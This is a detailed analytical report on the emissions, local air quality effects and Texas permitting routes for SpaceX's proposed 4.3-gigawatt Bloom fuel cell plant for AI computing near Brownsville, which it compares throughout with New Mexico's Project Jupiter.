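Bloom had deployed more than 1.5 GW of fuel cells across over 1,200 sites by February 2026, according to its data sheet, though that total doesn't show how much was running at any one time. The average site has about 1.25 MW. SpaceX's plant would have nearly three times the capacity of all those sites combined.

In late 2024 Bloom announced an 80 MW project across two sites in South Korea and called it the largest fuel cell installation in history. SpaceX's proposed 4.3 GW would be more than 50 times as large. Newer data center projects may be larger than the Korean one.

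The units are identical, so the cells shouldn't behave differently in a larger plant. Connecting them is harder, because the plant must distribute gas evenly, keep voltage stable without a grid, and prevent one fault from shutting down many units. Bloom advertises availability of up to 99.998%, or about ten minutes of downtime a year. A small site with a grid connection can come close to that more easily than an isolated multi-gigawatt plant, where shared equipment such as a gas pipeline can fail.

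### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, the closest match to SpaceX's plan, is an Oracle and OpenAI campus under construction near Santa Teresa, New Mexico. Its developers first applied to build two gas-fired microgrids, or self-contained power systems, that were forecast to emit a combined total of close to 500 tons a year, according to the Albuquerque Journal. The state's air quality bureau treated the microgrids as separate. Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, told the paper that splitting the plant in two avoided stricter review.

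The developers withdrew those applications after more than 7,000 public comments and proposed a single fuel cell plant. Oracle (2026) presented the change as a way to cut emissions and water use. Bloom said the fuel cells would emit 92% less NOx than the turbines and diesel generators, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Project Jupiter Ditches Gas Turbines for Fuel Cell Microgrid to Power AI*. That implies the original design would have emitted about 465 tons of NOx, which is consistent with the Journal's figure.

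The new plant would have 2,462 MW of fuel cells and could run all year, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *Amended Notice of Public Hearing* (2026). The draft permit describes up to 2,275 clusters of units and would allow these yearly emissions:

| Pollutant | Tons per year |
|---|---|
| NOx | 37.2 |
| Carbon monoxide | 161.2 |
| VOC | 124.0 |
| Fine particles | 75.4 |
| Greenhouse gases | about 8.8 million |

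The permitted emissions of NOx, carbon monoxide and VOCs each include a margin of about 15% over the rates on Bloom's data sheet. The plant would have no pollution-control equipment. It would also have no diesel generators, so the fuel cells would have to provide all the backup power.

Elaine Cimino, director of the advocacy group Common Ground Rising, asked the state to reject the application or require much more study. Cimino's main objections, in *Project Jupiter and the Yucca Growth Infrastructures Air Permit Application* (2026), concern greenhouse gases, water and hazardous waste from worn-out cells. The greenhouse gas objection is strong, even though Cimino's figure of about ten million tons a year is higher than the state's. The water objection applies more to the data center than to the fuel cells, which use almost no water once running. Any large buyer should answer the waste objection,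 since regularly replacing parts would produce a steady stream of used stacks and sulfur filters. Cimino also points out that federal regulators have cited Bloom over waste handling.

New Mexico received the fuel cell application for the Project Jupiter data center on 27 April 2026 and declared it complete a month later (New Mexico Environment Department, 2026). The department told the public that a preliminary review found the plant would meet air quality standards. It then ordered a hearing because of high public interest (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center*) and set it for 14 September.

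An environmental group's court challenge also held up the permit. The state's Supreme Court unanimously lifted a stay on 17 September and rejected the challenge, according to Salas's *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026). In October, emails showed that agency staff had noticed some estimated pollutant concentrations doubling in newer modeling, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). Concentrations can rise even when total tonnage stays the same, because they also depend on stack height, weather and where people are.

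That same month, Oracle and its partner proposed an enforceable cap on the fuel cells' operating output. In WebWire's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*, Oracle said the cap would cut permitted emissions by about 35% and greenhouse gases to 5.7 million tons, without changing the planned computing capacity.

If emissions are proportional to output, the cap is about 1.6 GW, leaving more than a third of the 2,462 MW in reserve. That reserve would cover repairs and make up for aging stacks. With the same share in reserve, SpaceX's 4.3 GW would supply only about 2.8 GW at a time, enough to run around 1.0 to 1.2 million GPUs under the earlier assumptions about overhead and chip power. This is at or below the low end of the earlier estimate.

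Even with the cap, the timetable remained unsettled. As of 30 October, neither the agency nor the hearing officer would make an official decision on the schedule, which Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) describes as unrealistic. Days later the state and the developers jointly asked to delay the hearing, according to Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). It was the developers' first request to slow the process. More than six months after the developers had applied for the fuel cells, the buildings they had already constructed still had no power.

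## Checking the emissions figures and their local effect

The plant's capacity and the emission rates on Bloom's data sheet are enough to reproduce SpaceX's yearly emissions totals. Running at 4,300 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year, the roughly 13,230 Energy Servers would generate about 37.7 million megawatt-hours. Multiplying that by Bloom's rates and dividing by 2,000 pounds per ton gives almost exactly the totals that 凤凰网科技 relayed from TechCrunch.

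| Pollutant | Bloom's rate, pounds per megawatt-hour | Calculated tons a year | Reported tons a year | Calculated tons plus 15% | Tons at California's certification limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOx | 0.003 | 56.5 | 57 | 65 | 1,318 |
| VOC | 0.010 | 188.3 | 188 | 217 | 377 |
| Carbon monoxide | 0.013 | 244.8 | 245 | 282 | 1,883 |

Dividing the reported emissions totals by the electricity the fuel cells would generate at full output all year gives 0.00303, 0.00998 and 0.01301 pounds per megawatt-hour. These figures are too close to Bloom Energy's published rates to be a coincidence, so SpaceX almost certainly used those rates, assumed full output all year and added no margin for error. Assuming full output is cautious because no plant achieves it all year, but using the manufacturer's rates without a margin could understate emissions. Project Jupiter's developers added a 15% margin,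 which would raise SpaceX's carbon monoxide figure to 282 tons, above the 250-ton limit.

### The evidence for Bloom's rates

California's certification of the 325-kilowatt model is only weak support for the carbon monoxide rate on the data sheet. In *Executive Order DG-058* (2024), the California Air Resources Board accepted that the unit emits no more than 0.07 pounds of NOx, 0.10 of carbon monoxide and 0.02 of VOC per megawatt-hour. It also accepted Bloom's evidence that the unit stays within those limits as it ages. But the carbon monoxide limit is nearly eight times the data sheet's rate. A 4.3-gigawatt plant could meet California's standard and still emit more than 1,800 tons of carbon monoxide a year.

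Bloom Energy (2025) names the California regulators' methods behind its emissions figures. Its current data sheet doesn't give the number of units tested, their ages or the spread of the results.

Alexander Wallack, who filed a public comment opposing Project Jupiter's permit, writes in *Issues with Air Permit* that the developers relied on three four-hour tests in 2026 of a unit rated at 65 kilowatts. This rating is exactly a fifth of an Energy Server's output, so the test unit was probably a single power module.

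Testing one module is a reasonable approach because a large plant consists of many thousands of copies of the same module, and differences between them would mostly average out. But an error in the measured average would remain in the plant's total. SpaceX's carbon monoxide total requires an average accurate to within 2%, and twelve hours of testing can't establish it that precisely.

Nobody has measured emissions from a plant of this size either. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Statement of Basis* (2026), which explains Project Jupiter's draft permit, lists other Bloom projects for comparison, and the largest one operating is a 24.9 MW plant in Delaware. Wallack's claim that Project Jupiter would be a thousand times larger than any existing Bloom installation is therefore too high by a factor of at least ten, but the worry about its scale is fair.

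### The carbon monoxide margin

Carbon monoxide emissions would reach 250 tons a year if the fuel cells emitted 0.0133 pounds per megawatt-hour instead of 0.0130, an increase of 2%. Rounding alone could account for that difference, because any rate between 0.0125 and 0.0135 would appear as 0.013 on a data sheet. That range corresponds to 235 to 254 tons a year.

The plant's 5-ton margin comes to about three quarters of a pound per Energy Server per year, which is roughly what each unit emits in a week of normal running.

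Aging could use up the margin quickly. Bloom's efficiency range implies that fuel use per megawatt-hour eventually rises by 23%. If carbon monoxide rises in step with fuel, a drop in efficiency from 65% to less than 64% would be enough to reach 250 tons. Bloom gives a range for carbon dioxide to reflect aging, but only one number for carbon monoxide. The plant's long-run average would be higher if that number comes from new equipment, but aging would matter much less if it is for a typical mid-life unit.

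Start-up emissions are harder to estimate. A cold unit burns fuel for hours before it generates electricity, and a burner that is still warming up tends to emit more carbon monoxide. Venting gas during filter changes is a much smaller source of emissions. New Mexico would limit Project Jupiter's venting to 0.34 tons of VOC a year, which scales to about 0.6 tons for SpaceX, and raw natural gas contains practically no carbon monoxide. New Mexico's reviewers still refused to exempt the venting because nothing inherently limits how often the operator would do it.

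Running at part load could raise or lower the emissions rate. Fuel cells are usually more efficient at lower current, up to a point. But when AI computers suddenly stop drawing power, fuel already on its way to the cells reaches the burner unused, and the burner may not burn all of it cleanly. Batteries that absorb these swings in demand would therefore help with emissions as well as voltage.

Spare capacity works in SpaceX's favor, because total emissions fall when units sit idle or run below their rating.

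| Case | Carbon monoxide, tons a year |
|---|---|
| Bloom's rate, full output all year | 245 |
| Highest rate that rounds to 0.013, full output | 254 |
| Bloom's rate plus 15%, full output | 282 |
| Rate rises with fuel use as average efficiency falls from 65% to 54%, full output | 295 |
| Same rise, 80% average output | 236 |
| Bloom's rate, 95% average output | 233 |
| Bloom's rate, 80% average output | 196 |

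Actual emissions would probably total less than 250 tons if SpaceX keeps a generous reserve, even with aging stacks. A regulator can count on that reserve only if the permit requires it. An annual output limit at about 89% of the maximum would leave room for the full 15% margin, and SpaceX would lose little by accepting the limit because it needs spare units anyway.

Wallack also suggests putting catalysts on the exhaust, which he says could remove more than 90% of the NOx and carbon monoxide. That may be optimistic, because the exhaust is already very dilute. But the catalysts wouldn't have to work especially well, since removing only 15% of the carbon monoxide would bring SpaceX down to 208 tons.

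### Carbon dioxide

At full output, the plant would emit 12.8 to 15.7 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, based on Bloom's rates of 679 to 833 pounds per megawatt-hour. The lower rate is for new stacks. At Bloom's lifetime average efficiency of 54%, the total would be about 15.4 million tons. Scaling up New Mexico's estimate for Project Jupiter gives the same result.

This is roughly what W.A. Parish, a very large coal and gas plant near Houston, has emitted in recent years. It is also nearly twice the combined emissions of two utilities that Wallack uses for comparison, El Paso Electric (3.1 million tons in 2025) and PNM, New Mexico's largest utility (5.3 million tons in 2022). Even Project Jupiter's smaller plant could emit more greenhouse gases than the cities of Albuquerque and Las Cruces combined, according to KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project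 Jupiter air quality permit* (2026).

Critics of Project Jupiter often give its emissions as ten million tons, while the state gives 8.8 million. The higher figure comes from the developers, who also applied their 15% safety factor to greenhouse gases and got 10.1 million. The New Mexico Environment Department removed the safety factor, saying the estimate was already high.

Bloom's carbon dioxide rates leave out methane, which traps far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. New Mexico's draft permit would require at least 98% of the gas entering the site to reach the fuel cells. The remaining 2% is mostly an allowance for meter error. But if the Brownsville plant did leak 2% of its gas, the leak would have the warming effect of about 3 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, adding a fifth to the effect of the exhaust. Leaks from wells and pipelines would add more.

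The plant's greenhouse gas emissions don't decide which federal review it needs, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that greenhouse gases alone cannot make a plant a major source. The New Mexico Environment Department followed that approach in July, when it listed Project Jupiter's 8.8 million tons of greenhouse gases "for reporting purposes only" and classed the plant as minor for this purpose. A plant that needs major source review for another pollutant has also had to consider how to limit its greenhouse gases. The EPA weakened the legal basis for that requirement in February 2026, when it repealed its finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health. So if SpaceX keeps the plant's carbon monoxide below 250 tons, it would face no federal permit limit on the plant's carbon dioxide.

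### Nitrogen oxides from the turbines next door

The fuel cells would emit far less NOx per megawatt-hour than the turbines that TCEQ has approved for the same site. Those 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of 748 MW, would emit about 458 tons of NOx if they ran all year, according to a calculation relayed by 凤凰网科技. That is about 0.14 pounds per megawatt-hour, 46 times the fuel cells' rate. Generating 4.3 GW with such turbines would release about 2,600 tons a year.

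The turbines will not run that much, because their permit caps their NOx emissions at just under 249 tons a year. Even so, they could emit more than four times as much NOx as the fuel cells while supplying only about a tenth as much electricity. Together, the two plants could emit about 306 tons a year, 81% of it from the turbines.

TechCrunch gave a different figure, 244 tons of NOx from eight of the original 35 turbines, which it said would stay at the site to power a data center with conventional chips. But the eight largest of the 35 would emit only about 130 tons in a full year, based on the ratings The 956 Report published and the average emission rate of all 35. The figure better fits the eight permanent GE Vernova turbines in SpaceX's September application. Those total 708 MW and would emit 244 tons at about 0.08 pounds per megawatt-hour, a normal rate for turbines with good catalysts.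 If TechCrunch's source meant those turbines, the conventional data center would have about 700 MW, not the 170 MW estimated earlier.

### Air quality around Brownsville

SpaceX has not published any air modeling for the fuel cells, and accounts of its application don't mention any. Modeling uses weather records, stack heights and terrain to estimate how much pollution people near a plant would breathe, which yearly tonnage can't show. This absence is not unusual in Texas, where The Texas Tribune found that many data centers had no environmental review.

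The EPA has not designated Cameron County as violating any of its outdoor air limits. The county is closest to the limit for fine particles, which are under 2.5 micrometers (PM2.5). In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual PM2.5 limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter, and Brownsville's readings have been close to the new limit, partly because of smoke from Mexico and Central America and dust from the Sahara. The agency later asked a court to strike down the lower limit.

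The reported totals for SpaceX's fuel cells don't include fine particles. New Mexico's draft permit uses an emission rate of 0.00608 pounds per megawatt-hour for them, before adding a safety margin. At 4.3 GW, that comes to about 115 tons a year, or 132 with the margin.

The best available guide to the local effect is the modeling for Project Jupiter, which uses the same fuel cells. Trinity Consultants did that modeling and also prepared SpaceX's turbine application. The table shows the highest concentrations from the New Mexico Environment Department's *10883 Yucca Growth Infrastructure-YGI Microgrid Modeling Review Report* (2026), multiplied by 1.52, the ratio of SpaceX's emissions tonnage to Project Jupiter's. The concentrations are in micrograms per cubic meter and exclude pollution already in the air.

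| Pollutant and period | Project Jupiter | Scaled to SpaceX | Federal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide, 1 hour | 29 | 44 | 40,000 |
| Nitrogen dioxide, 1 hour | 5.7 | 8.6 | 188 |
| Nitrogen dioxide, annual | 0.33 | 0.50 | 100 |
| PM2.5, 24 hours | 3.2 | 4.8 | 35 |
| PM2.5, annual | 0.75 | 1.1 | 9 |

Carbon monoxide emissions could determine the kind of review the plant gets, but they would hardly affect the neighbors, since the scaled peak is about a thousandth of the federal limit. Fine particles matter much more. An extra 1.1 micrograms per cubic meter is about an eighth of the annual limit of 9, and in a place already near that limit, it could push the air at the plant's fence above it.

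The increase would be smaller at most homes. Project Jupiter's highest annual particle level was at the fence line, about 1,700 feet from the plant's center. Its highest one-hour levels of carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide were on hills nine to eleven miles away, and the coastal plain around Brownsville has no such hills. Stack height would also affect the increase. New Mexico would require Project Jupiter's exhaust to leave at least 30 feet above the ground, while an Energy Server is about 8 feet tall. Reports on SpaceX's application don't say whether the company plans stacks.

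The exhaust figures are another reason to treat the table as a rough guide. The New Mexico review lists 2,275 stacks, each 8.2 feet across, with exhaust leaving at 16.4 feet per second and 350°F. That much exhaust would carry about 6 GW of heat, but the gas allowed by the draft permit contains only about 4.7 GW of energy, and more than half of that becomes electricity. Either the dimensions in the review are wrong or the modeling used far too much hot exhaust. Hotter and more plentiful exhaust rises higher, so if the modeling used too much, real concentrations near the plant would be higher than those in the table.

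Ozone is less of a concern from the fuel cells alone. New Mexico's documents give different figures for Project Jupiter's effect. The modeling review gives an increase of 1.546 micrograms per cubic meter, and the Statement of Basis gives 0.18. Both are below 1.96, about one part per billion, the level at which the state would call the effect significant. Scaled to SpaceX's tonnage, the higher figure would exceed that level, while the lower one would remain far below it. The lower figure is more believable, because raising ozone by one part per billion generally takes well over a hundred tons of NOx, even where conditions favor ozone formation. The turbines, with up to 249 tons, are more likely to have a measurable effect.

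New Mexico's reviewers also considered fine particles that form later, when NOx and sulfur dioxide react in the air. They estimated these at about a thousandth of a microgram, so nearly all the fine particles would come directly from the stacks.

The coordinates in the turbine application put the site about nine miles northeast of downtown Brownsville. The wind usually blows from the southeast, which would carry exhaust over the port and toward Los Fresnos, a small city about ten miles away. Winter cold fronts bring north winds that would carry it toward the Rio Grande and Matamoros, Mexico. Accounts of the application don't give the distance to the nearest home, which a modeler would need to estimate the highest exposure.

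Petroleum tanks along the ship channel also release organic vapors into this air, and ships, trucks and ship-recycling yards add NOx and particles. Farther east on the channel, NextDecade is building Rio Grande LNG, a terminal that will chill natural gas into a liquid for export, and another company plans a second terminal beside it. Rio Grande LNG needed major source review, so its allowed emissions are in a higher class than those SpaceX has applied for. Modeling for the fuel cells would be most useful if it included the terminals and SpaceX's turbines. New Mexico's reviewers did something similar for Project Jupiter, drawing on 351 other emissions sources within about 30 miles.

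### Noise and water

The 13,000 fuel cell units would inevitably cause some noise pollution, although Bloom Energy's slides advertise "No Noise Pollution." One unit makes up to 65 decibels at 10 feet. If all the units were a mile from a listener with nothing in the way, their combined sound would be about 52 decibels, similar to light traffic and easy to hear on a quiet night in the country. The actual level would probably be lower, since the units would block some of each other's sound and the ground and air would absorb more. The turbines and the data center's cooling fans may well be louder than the fuel cells.

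The fuel cells would add little to the area's demand for water, since they use almost none once running. Cooling the computers could take far more, depending on the design, but SpaceX has not published a figure.

### The baselines behind "cleaner"

Bloom, Oracle and their critics mostly use compatible numbers but compare the fuel cells with different things. In a 2019 technical note filed with US securities regulators, Bloom Energy compared its units with the grid's non-baseload plants, which raise and lower their output to follow demand and are often older and dirtier. That baseline is sensible for a hospital or store that would otherwise buy grid power, but not for Brownsville, where the computers would be new demand and the fuel cells would not displace any existing plant.

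Oracle (2026) claims about 92% less NOx than Project Jupiter's abandoned design, which used turbines and diesel generators. A similar baseline would be fair for SpaceX, which has already installed more than a gigawatt of turbines in Mississippi and could plausibly do the same in Texas. Oracle also points out that the fuel cells could switch to hydrogen or biogas once enough becomes available. The technology allows this, but that possibility doesn't justify counting lower emissions now.

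New Mexico's modeling review lists about 1.4 tons a year of benzene, methanol and xylenes from Project Jupiter, mostly methanol. These amounts are small for such a large plant and well under the federal thresholds for major sources of toxic pollutants. Still, *Setting the Record Straight on Fuel Cells and Toxic Chemicals*, by a senior vice president at Oracle (Pitcock, 2026), goes further than the evidence when it answers "no" to the question of whether fuel cells create toxic chemicals.

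Cimino argues that the plant should be compared with having no plant at all. In her view, regulators should ask whether its emissions are significant, and it is irrelevant whether another fossil-fuel plant would be worse. She also warns that approval would commit the region to decades of gas use. Wallack similarly focuses on total emissions, comparing the plant's with those of whole utilities. Judging a plant by its total emissions can make any large plant look bad, because it ignores how much electricity the plant produces.

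But total emissions are especially relevant in Brownsville, because the fuel cells' low NOx emissions may allow SpaceX to build on this scale. With turbines like those already approved, a 250-ton limit on NOx would restrict average output to about 400 MW, and the turbines would emit roughly 2 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. The fuel cells could supply ten times as much power under the same limit. They would emit less carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour than the turbines, but about seven times as much in total.

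## Which air permit a plant this size needs in Texas

The 250-ton limit comes from a federal program called Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD), or major source review. The program covers places where the air meets federal standards, including Cameron County. A major new source of pollution there must pass the review before construction starts. A smaller source needs only a state authorization, which in Texas can take weeks and involve no public notice. SpaceX estimates that its fuel cells would be 5 tons under the limit for carbon monoxide, which would make them a smaller source.

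### The 250-ton threshold

The threshold applies to a plant's potential to emit, meaning the most it could emit in a year under its physical limits and any enforceable permit limits. For example, the Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Texas, considered a planned gas export terminal in Port Arthur that could emit more than 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The terminal therefore counted as major, and its developer needed a PSD permit.

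The 250-ton threshold for a major source applies to each pollutant separately. SpaceX's fuel cells would emit 490 tons of NOx, VOC and carbon monoxide combined, but the plant would still be a minor source because no single pollutant reaches the threshold.

For 28 listed kinds of plant, the threshold is only 100 tons. The list includes steam-electric plants that burn fossil fuel at more than 250 million Btu an hour. SpaceX's fuel cells would use gas at about a hundred times that rate, so their threshold depends on whether they count as steam-electric. The EPA holds combined-cycle plants to 100 tons because they use steam to generate power, while simple-cycle turbines, which don't, have a 250-ton threshold. Bloom's fuel cells make steam only for reforming the gas and have no steam turbine, so the 250-ton threshold most likely applies to them too.

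The New Mexico Environment Department evidently read the list the same way. Its draft permit for Project Jupiter would let the fuel cells emit 161 tons of carbon monoxide a year, but still classed the plant as minor. Texas doesn't have to follow New Mexico, but both states apply the same federal list. Under a 100-ton threshold, SpaceX's plant would be major for both carbon monoxide and VOC.

The distinction could also affect SpaceX's permanent turbines next door. If the company later added steam generators to them to save fuel, the threshold for that plant would fall to 100 tons, far below its present NOx limit of almost 249 tons.

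Title V, a second federal program, requires an operating permit for most plants that could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. Companies may "legally avoid" this requirement by accepting enforceable limits below the threshold, according to EPA guidance quoted in Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025). SpaceX's emissions figures are too high for that, so both of its plants would need operating permits. These permits involve public comment and EPA review, but a company can generally build the plant before getting one.

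### What major source review involves

A plant that is major for one pollutant must also undergo review for any others it would emit in significant amounts. The federal cutoffs for significance are 100 tons a year for carbon monoxide, 40 for NOx, 40 for VOC and 10 for fine particles (PM2.5). SpaceX's reported totals exceed the first three cutoffs, and the 115 tons of fine particles calculated earlier would be more than ten times the fourth. So another 5 tons of carbon monoxide, which would hardly affect anyone's health, would bring the fine particles under full review as well.

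The applicant must use the best available control technology. Under the Fifth Circuit's summary, the applicant must generally reduce pollution as far as cost and other practical concerns allow. The Texas Supreme Court held in the Port Arthur case that the technology must already have a proven record. That reading would help SpaceX if a reviewer suggested catalysts on the exhaust. Project Jupiter would have none, and SpaceX could argue that nobody has shown they work on fuel cells at this scale.

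Air modeling would probably matter more. The applicant has to show that its plant's emissions, added to existing pollution, would not exceed a federal air quality limit. EPA guidance calls for a full study that includes neighboring sources if the plant alone would add more than 0.13 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic meter to the annual average. Scaling up Project Jupiter's results gave 1.1 micrograms for SpaceX, so the study would have to include the turbines and the gas terminals along the ship channel. SpaceX could still pass, perhaps by using taller stacks or moving the units away from the fence.

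The public can also read the draft permit and comment on it, normally for at least 30 days. For example, TCEQ's *Preliminary Determination Summary* for NRG's power plant near Houston came with instructions for the company to put the draft permit and preliminary decision in a public place named in the notice. In Texas, people the plant would affect can also request a contested-case hearing, which resembles a trial before an administrative judge.

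Federal law gives the agency a year to decide once an application is complete, and lawsuits can take much longer. Port Arthur LNG applied in 2019, and the dispute over its permit was still before the Fifth Circuit in August 2025. Texas can decide faster under a program in which applicants pay a surcharge for overtime and contract reviewers, which law professor Tracy Hester describes in *The Great Power Secession* (2026). Hester's example is a 519 MW engine plant that reportedly got its permit three weeks after applying. Full major source review includes a 30-day comment period, so the plant may not have gone through it.

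Texas has approved very large plants under major source review. In February, TCEQ's commissioners approved 93 turbines with more than 5 GW of capacity for the developer Fermi America, according to *Texas approves data center behemoth's massive gas power play* (Plautz, 2026). SpaceX could therefore get a permit even if its fuel cells turned out to be a major source, but it would have to publish more evidence and probably wait longer.

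### The Texas routes below the threshold

A company must have some form of authorization "before any actual work is begun," according to the Texas Administrative Code's *Rule §116.110 Applicability* (2022). The table compares Texas's three main routes for minor sources with major source review. The times are typical, and an incomplete application or a dispute can lengthen any of them.

| Route | Notice of each project | Contested-case hearing | State fee | Usual time |
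|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit by rule | none | no | up to $450 | immediate to several weeks |
| Standard permit for power generation | none | no | $900 | weeks to a few months |
| Case-by-case permit | yes | available to affected people | up to $75,000 | most of a year |
| Major source review | yes | available to affected people | up to $75,000 | about a year |

A permit by rule is a set of conditions in the state's regulations. A company that meets them can build, though in some cases it must first register with TCEQ. Legislators and regulators intended this route for small, common equipment, but emergency diesel generators totaling more than 150 MW at one data center could qualify, according to Hester.

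A standard permit is also written in advance for a whole class of equipment. The applicant registers under it by showing that its equipment meets the terms. TCEQ's standard permit for electric generating units took effect in 2001, and the agency revised it in 2007. The public could comment on the permit then, but Hester notes that individual registrations come with no public notice or right to a hearing. The applicant must renew its registration every ten years, according to TCEQ.

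For a case-by-case permit, agency staff write terms for one particular plant. Texas requires best available control technology here too, even for a minor source, and staff can ask for modeling. The fee depends on the project's cost, and SpaceX would pay the maximum for a multibillion-dollar plant. That amount is trivial for SpaceX, so the routes differ mainly in time and public scrutiny.

### The likely route for the fuel cells

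Published accounts of the fuel-cell application don't specify which type of air permit SpaceX is seeking. The fuel cells would emit 188 tons of volatile organic compounds a year, too much for a permit by rule, which Texas generally limits to 25 tons. SpaceX's carbon monoxide estimate is meant to keep the project out of major source review. The remaining options are the standard permit and the case-by-case permit.

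The standard permit seems more likely. It covers "engines, turbines, fuel cells, or other devices," according to TCEQ's technical summary, and SpaceX had registered its turbines under it two months earlier. The fuel cells would also easily meet its main emission limit. Bloom's rate is 0.003 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour, and the permit allows 0.14 for generating units over 10 MW that run more than 300 hours a year. Smaller new units face the same limit.

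A newer standard permit for natural gas generators, in force since January 2025, would not suit this plant. It appears to be mainly for backup power, while SpaceX's fuel cells would run around the clock. TCEQ's draft of the *Air Quality Standard Permit for Natural Gas Electric Generating Units* set emission limits for engines and let each one run only 400 hours a year. TCEQ (2025) presented the final version as a more flexible alternative to a permit by rule.

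SpaceX may still have chosen a case-by-case permit. Reporters have called the filing a permit application instead of a registration, but they used the same words for the turbines. A case-by-case permit would require SpaceX to publish a notice within about a month of TCEQ declaring the application complete. If TCEQ approves the fuel cells without a published notice, SpaceX almost certainly used the standard permit.

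The older standard permit's central emission limit is for NOx, but the fuel cells' classification depends on carbon monoxide. An enforceable carbon monoxide limit would therefore have to come from SpaceX's own registration. Under Texas rules, the maximum emission rates that a company states in a registration become conditions of its permit. SpaceX's figure of 245 tons would then be binding, though the registration would still need a reliable way to measure the emissions.

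### The turbine permit

SpaceX used the standard permit for its turbines. Its consultant, Trinity Consultants, filed the registration on 8 September with a one-page cover letter and a $900 fee, according to The 956 Report. TCEQ approved it on 16 November, 69 days later, despite a statewide pause on data center permits during part of that time.

SpaceX described two phases. The first would use temporary turbines, most of them small enough to move by truck:

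| Turbine | Number | Rating of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova TM2500, Gen 6 | 6 | 25.4 MW | 152.4 MW |
| GE Vernova TM2500, Gen 8 | 2 | 27.4 MW | 54.8 MW |
| Mitsubishi FT8 | 9 | 27.1 MW | 243.9 MW |
| Solar SMT-130 | 18 | 16.48 MW | 296.6 MW |
| All temporary turbines | 35 | | 747.7 MW |

In the second phase, eight GE Vernova 7E turbines of 88.56 MW each, about 708 MW in total, would replace the temporary turbines. Thomas describes the approved permit the same way. SpaceX said the permanent turbines would start running as crews removed the temporary ones, but it gave no dates, so the temporary phase has no fixed length.

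SpaceX proposed limiting NOx emissions from the temporary turbines to 248.86 tons a year, just under the 250-ton threshold. TCEQ kept that limit in the permit, according to 凤凰网科技.

The estimate of 458 tons of NOx for a full year's running almost certainly comes from the standard permit's limit of 0.14 pounds per megawatt-hour. Running 747.7 MW of turbines for 8,760 hours would generate about 6.55 million megawatt-hours, which at that limit would produce 458.5 tons. The estimate is therefore the most the turbines could emit in a year while meeting the limit, and their actual emissions may be lower. A process diagram in SpaceX's filing includes exhaust treatment, which could reduce them.

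How much the turbines can run depends on that rate:

| Average NOx rate, pounds per megawatt-hour | Tons at full output all year | Share of full output that 248.86 tons allows | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 458 | 54% | 406 MW |
| 0.10 | 328 | 76% | 568 MW |
| 0.08 | 262 | 95% | 710 MW |

If the turbines emitted at the standard permit's rate of 0.14, SpaceX could run all of them for about six and a half months before using up the year's allowance, or all year at a little over half power. Neither would suit an AI data center that needs about 700 MW around the clock. SpaceX expects either a much smaller load at first or lower emissions from the turbines. To run at full output all year, they would have to average below 0.076.

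If some of the permanent turbines start while temporary ones are still running, their combined emissions have to stay under the threshold. If each phase had a separate allowance of nearly 250 tons and SpaceX could use both in the same twelve months, the plant could emit nearly 500 tons in that time.

### What makes an emissions cap count

A plant can lawfully remain a minor source by accepting a cap on its emissions, even if its machines could emit far more. The definition of potential to emit accounts for enforceable limits on how the plant operates, such as limits on its hours or fuel. This is reasonable because counting a full year of emissions from a turbine that can legally run for at most half the year would overstate the pollution.

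Courts and the EPA have been wary of permits that cap only the tons of pollution a plant emits. In a 1987 case against the wood-products company Louisiana-Pacific, a federal court in Colorado accepted limits on hours and production but rejected blanket limits on emissions. An inspector can check an hour meter or a fuel bill but may be unable to verify yearly emissions without continuous measurements. The EPA has since accepted some emissions caps when the permit specifies how the operator must measure and total its emissions.

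A sound cap for the turbines would require the operator to measure NOx continuously with instruments in the exhaust, add up the emissions every month, and compare the total for the last twelve months with the limit. The operator would then discover a violation without waiting for the end of the year. The total would include start-ups, shutdowns and periods when the exhaust treatment failed. A weak cap would let the operator use the manufacturer's emission rates and leave those periods out. The turbines' margin is less than half a percent of the limit, which is smaller than the error of even good instruments, which can be off by several percent.

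The fuel cells' 245-ton estimate already assumes full output all year, so SpaceX doesn't need to limit their hours, but it does need Bloom's carbon monoxide rate to be right for every year of the plant's life. Continuous monitors on 13,000 units would be impractical. TCEQ could instead require regular tests of a random sample, including old units, along with a limit on yearly electricity output or gas use, which meters can measure accurately.

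Federal rules also discourage a company from accepting a cap just to start building. If a plant later becomes major only because the agency relaxed its cap, it must go through major source review as though construction had not yet begun. The EPA's handbooks use the term "sham permits" for minor permits that precede major ones, according to The Texas Tribune. A sham is harder to prove than a relaxed cap, because it depends on what the company intended when it applied.

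### The dispute over standard permits

In *This permit, common for dry cleaners* (2026), a critique of Texas's permitting system, the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight reports that at least 38 Texas data centers have received minor permits since 2024 for on-site power sources, including more than 2,100 backup diesel generators. Together the generators may emit nearly 2,500 tons of NOx a year.

More than half of the data centers gave NOx estimates just below a threshold for stricter review. One in Whitney estimated 249.1 tons, and another near San Antonio, where the threshold was 100 tons, received permission for 99.8. The average was about 66 tons per data center, which suggests that many were avoiding the lower thresholds for areas with poor air quality, rather than the 250-ton threshold that applies to SpaceX. This clustering shows that developers design around the thresholds, which is legal,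 but it doesn't show that their estimates are false.

Floodlight's main example is the Stargate data center that the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene. Crusoe used minor permits for ten turbines and 62 diesel generators, which together may emit more than 1,000 tons of harmful pollutants a year. The following year, it applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines. Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the power plant, said she learned of the project only after construction began. Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee who now works for Public Citizen, said the developer has already built the facility by the time residents can comment.

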